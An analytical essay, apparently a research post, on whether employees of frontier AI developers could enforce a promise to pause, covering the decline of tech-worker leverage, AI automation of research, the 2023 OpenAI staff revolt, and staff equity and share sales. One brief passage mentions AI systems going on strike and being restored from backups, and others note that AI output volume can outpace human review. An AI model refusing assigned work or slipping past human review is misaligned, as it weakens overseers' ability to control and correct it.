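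Employees can fail to sway their company even when many of them agree. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. More than 600 Google employees later asked the company to refuse all classified work. Google and OpenAI signed deals that allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" in classified settings.

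*AI safety has 12 months left*, a forum post, treats the first letter as the best case for staff power, because the moral issue was simple, the opponent was obvious and people at rival companies joined in. Its author doubts that anyone would organise a similar petition about how to test a model for deception. This is a problem for pause promises, which often depend on technical judgements. It is less of a problem when the breach is flagrant, such as starting a training run the company had publicly ruled out.

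In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused to sign a contract without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The US government labelled it a supply chain risk, and OpenAI took the contract. A government could put similar pressure on a developer that paused. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

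Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one developer would mostly change which developer is ahead. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* estimated in May 2026 that the developers they trusted least were two to five months behind. If that estimate is right, a year-long halt would also need the support of staff at companies such as Elon Musk's xAI.

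This argument confuses whether a pause would be useful with whether staff could enforce it. Rivals may make a pause less useful, but they don't stop staff from making their own company keep its promise. Rivals affect staff power mainly because people who think a pause is futile are less likely to risk their jobs for it.

### The decline in tech workers' power

In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, Blanc (2026) interviewed JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who spent years trying to unionise technology companies. They say workers began losing power around 2022. Before then, engineers who disliked a job could easily find another, so employers gave them perks and often respected their politics. Then interest rates rose and companies became less willing to spend on staff. Many executives had also come to see employee activism as a threat, and they cut teams including AI ethics and content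 moderation. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) describes these layoffs as aimed quite precisely at troublemakers.

Tan and Redwine also doubt that a strike would do a company much harm. The New York Times' technology staff struck on the day of a presidential election, with high participation, and nothing major broke. Tan adds that many tech workers do research and development for future products, so the company keeps making money when they stop work.

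This objection is weaker at a frontier developer, because investors are paying largely for models that don't exist yet. DeepMind's union organisers have considered "research strikes", in which staff would keep making minor updates but avoid work likely to improve core products substantially. Such a strike wouldn't reduce this month's revenue, but it could delay the next model. Liguori thinks that existing systems also need constant maintenance and that companies couldn't withstand a strike by the people who run them. The New York Times strike is some evidence against this, though a newspaper's website probably needs less maintenance than a frontier model.

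While ordinary engineers were losing ground, competition for the most sought-after AI researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to Curi. Workers may also organise because they feel insecure, so a large petition can come from a workforce with very little leverage. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) links growing insecurity to the rise in unionisation. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that over 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the company's collection of data on their computer use to train AI.

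### How much of the work AI now does

AI is already taking over some of the work that makes researchers hard to replace. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that this estimate is also somewhat high.

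AI has also begun to do research. Anthropic had a group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, work on the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

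On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

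People still do the parts of the job that matter most for a pause. At OpenAI they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. The agents also need supervision. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

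Anthropic tested judgement more directly by asking its models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another model, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore good at correcting mistakes but still much worse than researchers at their best.

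Any power staff have now may not last if AI can do their work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60% (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

### What automation does to leverage

*AI safety has 12 months left* predicts that safety researchers could stop being scarce within 12 to 18 months, which would make it easier for a company to ignore their threats to leave. One commenter replied that safety researchers never had much leverage, and that the balance would shift only when AI replaced the star capabilities researchers. Another commenter called the claim that safety researchers have no leverage "really, really false".

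Under the enforcement condition, automation could quickly shrink staff's leverage. In the invented case where staff could enforce a pause of up to 4.5 months, a walkout would cost the company $5 billion. If agents could do half of the missing work, the walkout would cost $2.5 billion and the limit would fall to 2.25 months. Automation may also make each month of a pause more expensive, because a company with thousands of automated researchers gives up more progress when it stops. If a month of delay also cost $1 billion instead of $500 million, staff could enforce a pause of only about five weeks.

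Companies can also move computing power from stopped work to other work. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, computing power for reinforcement learning of Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This shift followed a security decision, but a company whose staff refused to work on one model could presumably do much the same if other people or agents were willing to use the capacity.

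Automation may make a breach harder to detect even if the company hides nothing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it becomes too hard for an expert to understand. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Staff who don't follow their own project closely are less likely to notice a skipped safeguard.

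They may also talk to each other less. Another Anthropic employee missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of one another, now that it is quicker to ask Claude. At OpenAI, fewer researchers go to other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. People probably learn a lot about other projects in such conversations and build some of the trust they would need to organise.

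AI systems are unlikely to take over the role of dissenting staff. *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) points out that a company could restore striking AI systems from backups. But agents leave detailed records of their work, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that this could make automated research easier to audit than human research. Whether it helps staff detect a breach depends on who may read the records.

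### Fewer people with more leverage each

Automation could also give more power to the staff it doesn't replace. When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic already finds that people can't review code as fast as its models write it. Suppose a developer's 1,000 researchers shrink to 50 who direct large teams of agents. If a dozen resigned, the developer would lose almost a quarter of the people directing its agents, and a dozen people can agree on a plan much more easily than several hundred.

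*The main impact from automated AI production*, a forum post, accepts that automation could make each worker more valuable for a time, but doubts this would last long in frontier research. Its author expects senior research directors and executives to keep their roles longest. These are the people most likely to have made the decision that other staff would want to challenge. A small group is also easier to pay off or intimidate than a whole workforce. Some employees might therefore keep their leverage, but whether they used it to enforce a pause would depend on the views of very few people.

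### Signs that leverage is rising or falling

Chan and colleagues propose that companies track their researcher headcount, the share of research spending that goes to capital, how researchers spend their time, and AI use in high-stakes decisions. They designed these measures to track automation and oversight, but the measures can also help indicate how much leverage staff have. The table adds pay and the effects of resignations.

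| Measure | Leverage is probably falling if | Leverage is probably holding or rising if |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount and pay | Both fall | Headcount falls but pay for those who remain rises |
| Researchers' time | They mostly approve work they have no time to understand | They mostly choose projects and correct agents |
| High-stakes decisions | Agents choose which large training runs to start | People choose, and the company can't easily replace them |
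| Resignations | Projects continue on schedule | Projects slip, or the company makes concessions to keep a team |

Capital's share of spending is harder to interpret as a measure of staff power. A company that spends far more on chips than on salaries loses more when a resignation leaves those chips idle, even though it may seem to depend less on its staff.

The most direct evidence of how much power staff have is what happens after resignations, which companies rarely publish. If agents at OpenAI began doing a much larger share of the planning, that would be an early warning that researchers were becoming easier to replace.

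## The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over Sam Altman's firing, the board agreed within two days to reinstate him. The board had not ordered a pause, and staff had several other reasons to be angry with it.

### Five days

Unusually, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's profit-making arm, and the company's charter put its duty to humanity ahead of its duty to investors. Most of the directors were independent and owned no shares, as Henshall explains in *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?* (2023). On paper, few boards in the industry had more freedom to put safety before profit.

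On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he soon resigned. Several senior researchers left later that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023).

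Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. On Sunday Murati told a director that she planned to bring them back. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that the directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. The Verge relayed a report that two other people had already turned the job down. Soon afterwards Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that it was hiring Altman, Brockman and unnamed colleagues for a new AI research team.

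Staff published their letter on Monday. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, counted over 500 signatures that morning. By the end of the day, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. The signatories included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Employees did not strike and kept the company's services running.

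On Monday night the directors were still willing to test whether staff would quit. On Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back under a new board. Three of the four directors gave up their seats: Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, although staff had asked every director to resign. In a message OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee. Three senior researchers had rejoined.

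### What staff demanded

The signatories asked all the directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint two new lead independent directors, and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for every OpenAI employee. The word "may" left them some room to stay, but they also warned that they would act "imminently".

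The OpenAI employees who signed the letter complained mostly about the board's competence and secrecy. OpenAI's leadership team had repeatedly asked for specific facts, and the directors had "never provided any written evidence", according to the passages of the letter in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

They also objected to the directors telling the leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the ...", a complaint reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever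 thought she had put it even more directly than that.

Toner's reply made sense under the charter. If a company exists to benefit humanity, there could be situations in which humanity is better off without it. A promise to pause depends on a milder version of this idea, because a company can keep it only if it is willing to accept serious losses for safety. Staff cited the remark as a sign that the directors were unfit, but nobody had told them why OpenAI's survival in November 2023 might be bad for the world. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner, but he testified that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

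### Why the threat worked

The board could not have run OpenAI with only the 23 people who had not signed the staff letter. Several of the company's top executives also opposed the board, including the one it had first chosen to replace Altman.

Microsoft's offer also made leaving much less frightening. Staff could expect to keep their salaries, colleagues and chief executive, and would not have to look for work individually. The software company Salesforce also offered to match the cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023).

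The Microsoft offer was less attractive than it looked. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises Business Insider interviews in which current and former employees described the threat to move there as a bluff. One said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, and called it the slowest of the major technology companies. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match employees' pay, and another employee doubted that it would make up for the OpenAI equity they would lose.

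Calling this bluff would still have been dangerous for the board. An employee's $2 million of OpenAI equity, for example, would probably have kept its value if Altman returned, but would have been worth very little if most of the staff left, even if that employee stayed. People who disliked the idea of working at Microsoft therefore had little to lose by signing, and would have had little reason to stay once a mass departure began. The company might have collapsed before the directors learned whether the staff meant it.

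The board had no replacement workforce. The closest it came was discussing a merger with Anthropic over the weekend. According to Sutskever's deposition, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Staff also had powerful allies. Some investors explored legal action against the board, and some considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the directors. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff letter. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, Nadella testified in 2026 that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible new directors and vetoed at least two, though he described this input as suggestions.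 This makes it hard to say what staff could have achieved on their own.

Staff who opposed a pause could hope for the same allies, but those trying to enforce one would probably face opposition from investors, and a large company would have much less reason to offer them all jobs. The revolt is therefore better evidence that staff can end a pause than that they can enforce one.

The board had badly misjudged how staff would react. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board, found that the old board had not expected it to destabilise the company, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Staff therefore failed to deter the dismissal, even though they had enough leverage to reverse it. Deterrence matters more for a pause promise, because a board can rehire a chief executive in a day but may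 be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous model.

### How far the dispute was about safety

Many people thought at the time that the board had dismissed Altman because he was moving too fast. The South China Morning Post, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that he had clashed with Sutskever and other directors over how quickly to develop AI and how to limit its harms. The investor Marc Andreessen shared posts that presented the dismissal as a victory for people who wanted to slow AI down.

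The board's choice of Shear encouraged this interpretation. VICE's *‘I’m a Doomer’* reports that in September 2023 he said that if AI was advancing at a speed of 10 and a pause meant 0, the right target was 1 or 2. One person familiar with the directors' discussions said Shear had won them over because he recognised the dangers of AI.

Staff received Shear badly. Employees at OpenAI's headquarters reportedly refused to attend an emergency meeting with him on Sunday, and staff answered the announcement of his appointment with an obscene emoji in the company's chat. They would probably have rejected almost anyone the board picked instead of Altman, whatever that person's views on AI. In their letter they complained that the board had replaced Murati, and did not mention Shear's opinions.

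Shear also never ordered a slowdown, so staff had no chance to show how they would treat a cautious chief executive who slowed their work. When he took the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have accepted without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. He promised an independent investigation and then helped to arrange Altman's return, which he called the route that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders", as Fortune (2023) reported.

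WilmerHale's findings support Shear's account. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause it. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and the new board had an interest in ending the controversy. But Shear had given a similar explanation while working for the old board, which makes WilmerHale's conclusion more believable.

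The board's trust in Altman was still connected to safety. McCauley testified that the directors doubted what he told them at a time when they expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). One of the allegations against him concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, needed a safety review. Sutskever later conceded that he did not know whether the review had taken place. A board that cannot trust what it hears about safety reviews will also struggle to tell whether the company is keeping a promise to pause.

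### What emerged later

Much of this testimony comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. The jury sided with Altman in 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, because the case was not about that.

The testimony showed that the written evidence staff had asked for existed. Before the dismissal, Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman, and had been considering this for at least a year. Murati had given him most or all of the screenshots in the memo. When staff complained on Monday that they had seen no written evidence, Sutskever and Murati both signed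 the complaint.

Showing staff the memo might not have won them over, because Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati's account and had not checked several claims with the people involved. He told the court in 2026 that the board had rushed the process, lacked experience and received poor legal advice. Even so, the directors asked staff to accept a drastic decision without explaining it. A company that paused might also be tempted to withhold its reasons, because it would not want to publish details of what a dangerous model can do.

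The journalist Keach Hagey, who published a biography of Altman in 2025, had reported that Sutskever expected employees to cheer Altman's removal. According to court records, Sutskever denied this under oath but confirmed Hagey's report that he had waited to act until the board's membership made the removal possible.

### How freely staff signed

The signatures of 97% of the workforce may overstate how strongly employees felt, since some told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Once several hundred names were on the letter, anyone who refused belonged to a small minority that Altman could easily identify if he returned. McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman had been phoning employees and telling them about an "evil coup". This report was second-hand, but such calls from the company's two best-known leaders would have been hard to ignore.

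Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems smarter than humans, was one of the few who did not sign the letter. He agreed that the directors should resign but disliked some of the letter's details, and said there had been pressure to sign. OpenAI later fired him. According to Aschenbrenner's account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, the company had asked him before the firing about his team's loyalty and what he had done during the revolt. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information, but he said he had been told that the deciding factor was a memo he wrote about poor security.

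The high percentage of signatures is at least weak evidence of what staff believed, although Mowshowitz argues that it is no evidence if the company punished people who did not sign. Staff could not have known in November what would happen to Aschenbrenner months later, though some may have guessed. Several senior researchers had also resigned on Friday, before there was a letter to sign or a Microsoft offer to accept, so at least their anger was real.

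Some people signed for reasons the letter did not mention. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she signed because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She saw Altman's return as the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

### Why they revolted

Money was clearly important. Employees were in the middle of a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to end in early December. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and Shontell thought the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Sohail put a typical equity package at about $2 million over four years, which meant that many employees stood to lose a life-changing sum within weeks. One employee said Altman was not the best chief executive but millions of dollars were at stake.

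Loyalty is harder to separate from financial interest, because Altman's return would also save the sale. On Monday many employees posted the same sentence online: "OpenAI is nothing without its people." This suggests loyalty to colleagues at least as much as to Altman. The Friday resignations are better evidence of personal loyalty, because those researchers quit before anyone had offered them new jobs, though they may also have been furious at the board's behavior.

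Staff said they revolted because they distrusted the board, and people with different interests agreed that the board had handled Altman's firing badly. Shear wrote that the process and communications had "seriously damaged our trust". Nadella testified that he never got clarity about what Altman had supposedly done wrong. An employee with no shares and no affection for Altman could still have worried about working for directors who acted without warning and would not explain their decision.

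The evidence that staff were opposing caution is weaker. Some probably believed that the board wanted to slow AI down and signed partly to prevent that. But Campbell and Sutskever, who both cared a great deal about safety, also signed, as did people who had no way of knowing the board's plans. Jakub Pachocki, one of the researchers who resigned on Friday, has since supported voluntary steps to slow development.

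Each motive leads to a different prediction about a pause.

| Main motive in 2023 | If the chief executive plans and explains the pause | If the board imposes it without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Staff resist if they expect to lose a lot, however good the reasons | They resist, and may fear an even bigger loss |
| Loyalty to Altman or colleagues | Most accept it, especially if their team stays together | They side with the chief executive if he objects |
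| Distrust of an unexplained decision | Most accept it if they find the reasons convincing | They are likely to revolt again |
| Opposition to caution | They resist, perhaps more strongly once they know how long it will last | They resist |

Money and distrust probably explain most of the revolt, with loyalty making it faster and more united. If so, a company that paused could avoid much of the anger by preparing its staff and giving its reasons, but it would still have to deal with the staff's financial losses. Its explanation might even make those losses seem more certain, because an employee who learned that a safety problem could take two years to solve would have good reason to expect the shares to fall.

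OpenAI's short halts in 2026 fit this view. Altman's own management ordered and publicly explained them, and they did not set off a revolt like the one in 2023.

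## What staff stand to lose: shares, tender offers and stock market listings

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees stood to lose a share sale that had not yet been completed. They have since sold far more stock, Anthropic's employees have also sold shares, and Anthropic has listed on the stock market. A pause today would affect some employees who have already made millions of dollars from selling shares and others whose wealth is all in shares they haven't sold.

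### Share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

Late in 2024, OpenAI arranged for its staff to sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, when the company was worth $157 billion. SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion of stock, and Goldman (2024) expected roughly 400 current and former employees to sell, an average of about $4 million each. According to Fortune (2024), each eligible current employee could sell up to $10 million, but former employees could count on selling only $2 million.

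The next big sale, in October 2025, was four times as large. OpenAI raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million after investors asked it to, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports from the Wall Street Journal. About 75 people sold the full $30 million, receiving roughly $2.25 billion between them, a third of the total. The other sellers averaged about $8 million each.

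Anthropic began an employee share sale in February 2026. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports that outside investors bought the shares, so the company did not spend its own cash.

| Sale | Valuation | Amount | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157 billion | $1.6 billion | Current staff up to $10 million each, former staff at least $2 million |
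| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Current and former staff who had held shares for two years, up to $30 million each |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | $350 billion | Under $6 billion | Current and former staff with at least a year at the company |

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic sold less than they could have. OpenAI made up to $10.3 billion of stock eligible for sale, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*, although the limit per person may explain some of the gap. At Anthropic, investors wanted $6 billion of shares but could not get them because employees were keeping their shares until the stock market listing, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*, citing Bloomberg.

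Employees who kept their Anthropic shares were betting that the company would keep growing. An employee who expected a long and costly pause in 2026 would have had a good financial reason to sell, so most of those who didn't sell presumably didn't expect one. Some may have expected a pause and cared little about the money, but that seems less likely.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by the end of the third trading session. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each on paper,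 although early employees presumably hold far more and recent hires far less.

Most of this wealth is still locked up. The lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the seven co-founders, and staff face strict limits on what they can sell before it ends.

| Date | What holders may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million shares belonging to current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
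| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | Four further batches of restricted shares, about 1.3 billion in all |
| Two trading days after the results for 2026 | Another 1.7 billion |
| By mid-May 2027 | The rest of most holders' shares |
| By mid-November 2027 | The rest of the founders' shares |

The first batch was 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's summary of the prospectus in *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and was worth about $26 billion at the offer price. But Anthropic capped first-day sales at 10% of the group's locked-up securities (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

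The lock-up covers former employees too, so anyone who resigned over a pause would still have to wait to sell. The lock-up also gives people a reason to keep quiet about a safety problem until they have sold, because a public warning could make them and their closest colleagues poorer.

Employees who wait to sell their shares can lose money. Shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, and The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* calls this bad news for employees who held on to theirs. No pause caused that fall, so staff at a paused company could lose money from both the pause and an unrelated fall in the share price, and blame the pause for all of it.

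How far a pause would lower Anthropic's share price depends partly on what investors already expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company to be telling investors in its filing that it will not slow down alone, and that it will lose to rivals unless it builds AI that improves itself. On that reading, a long unilateral pause would be an unwelcome surprise. Shortly after the listing, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and wrote that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). Investors who believed him would be less surprised by a pause.

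The listing also gave employees a small formal say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, which pays nothing and carries votes on a few limited matters. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. If the trust's directors insisted on a pause that the founders opposed, employees might therefore be able to help end it by voting, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's staff did. Employees cannot use this power alone, so it gives them little help in forcing a pause on reluctant founders.

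### Staff at Google and Meta

Google and Meta have been listed for many years. Their employees can generally sell shares soon after they vest, without waiting for a tender offer, and can spread the money across other investments. Both companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, which would continue if they stopped training larger models.

If a pause reduced the share price of Google's parent company by 5% (an invented figure), a DeepMind researcher with $2 million of unvested shares and no other shares in the company would lose $100,000. Many researchers earn much more than that in a year. The researcher would lose nothing if investors welcomed the pause, as they might if it saved tens of billions of dollars on chips.

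The contrast is weaker for star researchers. One who had been promised $200 million in Meta shares would lose $10 million from the same 5% fall. Investors have also come to value Google and Meta partly for their AI, so a pause that looked like surrender to rivals could push their share prices down by more than 5%. Even so, if money is the main reason staff would resist a pause, ordinary researchers at Google and Meta should resist it less than those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

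### What a 30% fall would cost one employee

The following example uses invented numbers for a developer whose value depends almost entirely on AI. It assumes that:

- The employee has a four-year grant of shares, worth $4 million at today's price.
- Two years have passed, so $2 million has vested and $2 million has not.
- In a tender offer, the employee can sell half of the vested shares, for $1 million.
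- In a lock-up, the employee has been able to sell only a tenth of the vested shares, for $200,000.
- A pause reduces the company's valuation by 30%, and the price of each share falls by the same proportion.
- Taxes and any new grants do not matter.

The employee's loss is 30% of whatever shares remain, vested or not.

| When the pause begins | Cash from sales | Vested shares kept | Unvested shares | Loss |
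|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a tender offer | $0 | $2 million | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| After a tender offer | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | $0.9 million |
| During a lock-up | $0.2 million | $1.8 million | $2 million | $1.14 million |

The tender offer reduces the loss by only a quarter, because half of the grant hasn't vested and the employee can't sell it. But it gives the employee $1 million in cash to live on during a pause, which a fall in the share price can't reduce. If the pause is announced before the sale, the employee has no cash from the grant, and investors might cancel the sale when they hear the news.

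The price could keep falling during a lock-up, when staff can't sell. If it fell 50% instead of 30%, the loss would grow from $1.14 million to $1.9 million. An employee free to sell could have avoided $360,000 of that loss by selling the vested shares after the initial 30% drop. Staff at a private company can't sell between tender offers either, but they don't see a new price every day.

These losses would affect early employees and recent hires differently. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* reports that some early grants at OpenAI have risen more than a hundredfold. Someone whose $40,000 grant had become $4 million would still have 70 times the original amount after a 30% fall. A recent hire who turned down other offers for $4 million of shares at today's price would have good reason to feel cheated by the same fall. A recent hire with stock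 options would fare worse, because there is nothing to gain from exercising an option to buy at today's price once the price has dropped.

Employees could also resign, which costs supporters of a pause more than opponents. If the company breaks its promise and its share price holds, a supporter who quits in protest gives up unvested shares worth $2 million, more than the pause would have cost them in any row of the table. If the company pauses instead, an opponent who quits gives up unvested shares that have already fallen to $1.4 million, and a rival that wants the opponent's skills may well replace those shares. A rival could make the supporter the same offer, but someone who quit over safety might not want to accept it.

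### The two effects of wealth

Unsold shares give staff a reason to want progress to continue. Savings let them act on their views, because they could pay their bills for years without a job. Selling some shares turns equity into savings, so it should make employees less opposed to a pause and more willing to take risks over one.

An employee with ten times as many shares loses ten times as much in a pause, but the first million dollars in cash adds far more to someone's freedom to quit than the tenth million does. A company that wanted its staff to be able to object would therefore do better to spread share sales across many employees than to concentrate them among a few. The $2.25 billion that went to about 75 people at OpenAI could have given 2,250 people $1 million each.

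It is hard to predict how people who sold the maximum would respond to a pause. They could probably afford to resign over almost anything, but many must have had shares left when they reached the limit. A researcher with $30 million in cash and $100 million in shares could lose $30 million on the shares in a pause and still never need to work again.

Savings also free opponents of a pause to act. A wealthy capabilities researcher bored by a halt could leave to found a start-up without needing an offer from Microsoft. In the enforcement condition, savings can therefore raise both the chance that supporters act and the chance that opponents do. Unsold equity, by contrast, mostly favours opponents, except when staff think that breaking the promise could lead to an accident or a government crackdown that would hurt the share price more than a pause would.

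There is fairly good evidence that unsold equity affects behaviour. OpenAI employees have said it was a major reason for their revolt. The evidence that banked money encourages dissent is weaker. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares there began to vest, still had his OpenAI equity to fall back on. Zarkesh had worked at Anthropic long enough to qualify for the 2026 share sale, but quit about three months before a listing that made many colleagues rich. On a standard vesting schedule, leaving then would have meant giving up more than half of the original grant. This suggests that conviction mattered a good deal, whether or not Zarkesh had sold any shares.

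A rise in resignations after each tender offer would be better evidence, but hard to interpret, because people who are tired or want to start a company also wait for a sale before they leave. Testing whether wealth encourages dissent would require comparing people who sold a lot of shares with similar people who could not sell, perhaps because they joined a month too late to qualify, and counting how many in each group publicly objected to something the company did. The companies have the records to do this but no obvious reason to publish the result.

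Some employees voiced concerns despite Anthropic's new wealth. Less than a week after the company's shares began trading, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen interviews, that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their leaders cared too much about winning the race. Some people thought all training of new models should stop, according to Wright. But the sources were anonymous, as one would expect of people with a lot to lose.

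### Promises to give the money away

Even employees who plan to donate most of their shares may have something to lose from a pause. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, Canelakes reports. The company matches pledges of shares three to one for long-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with another $53 billion at a price of $95 a share.

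These gifts can weaken an employee's personal motive to oppose a pause, because a fall in the price of donated shares doesn't make the employee poorer. Many OpenAI workers also moved unsold shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity until the donor recommends where to send it. They did this partly for tax reasons, so it isn't clear how generous they were.

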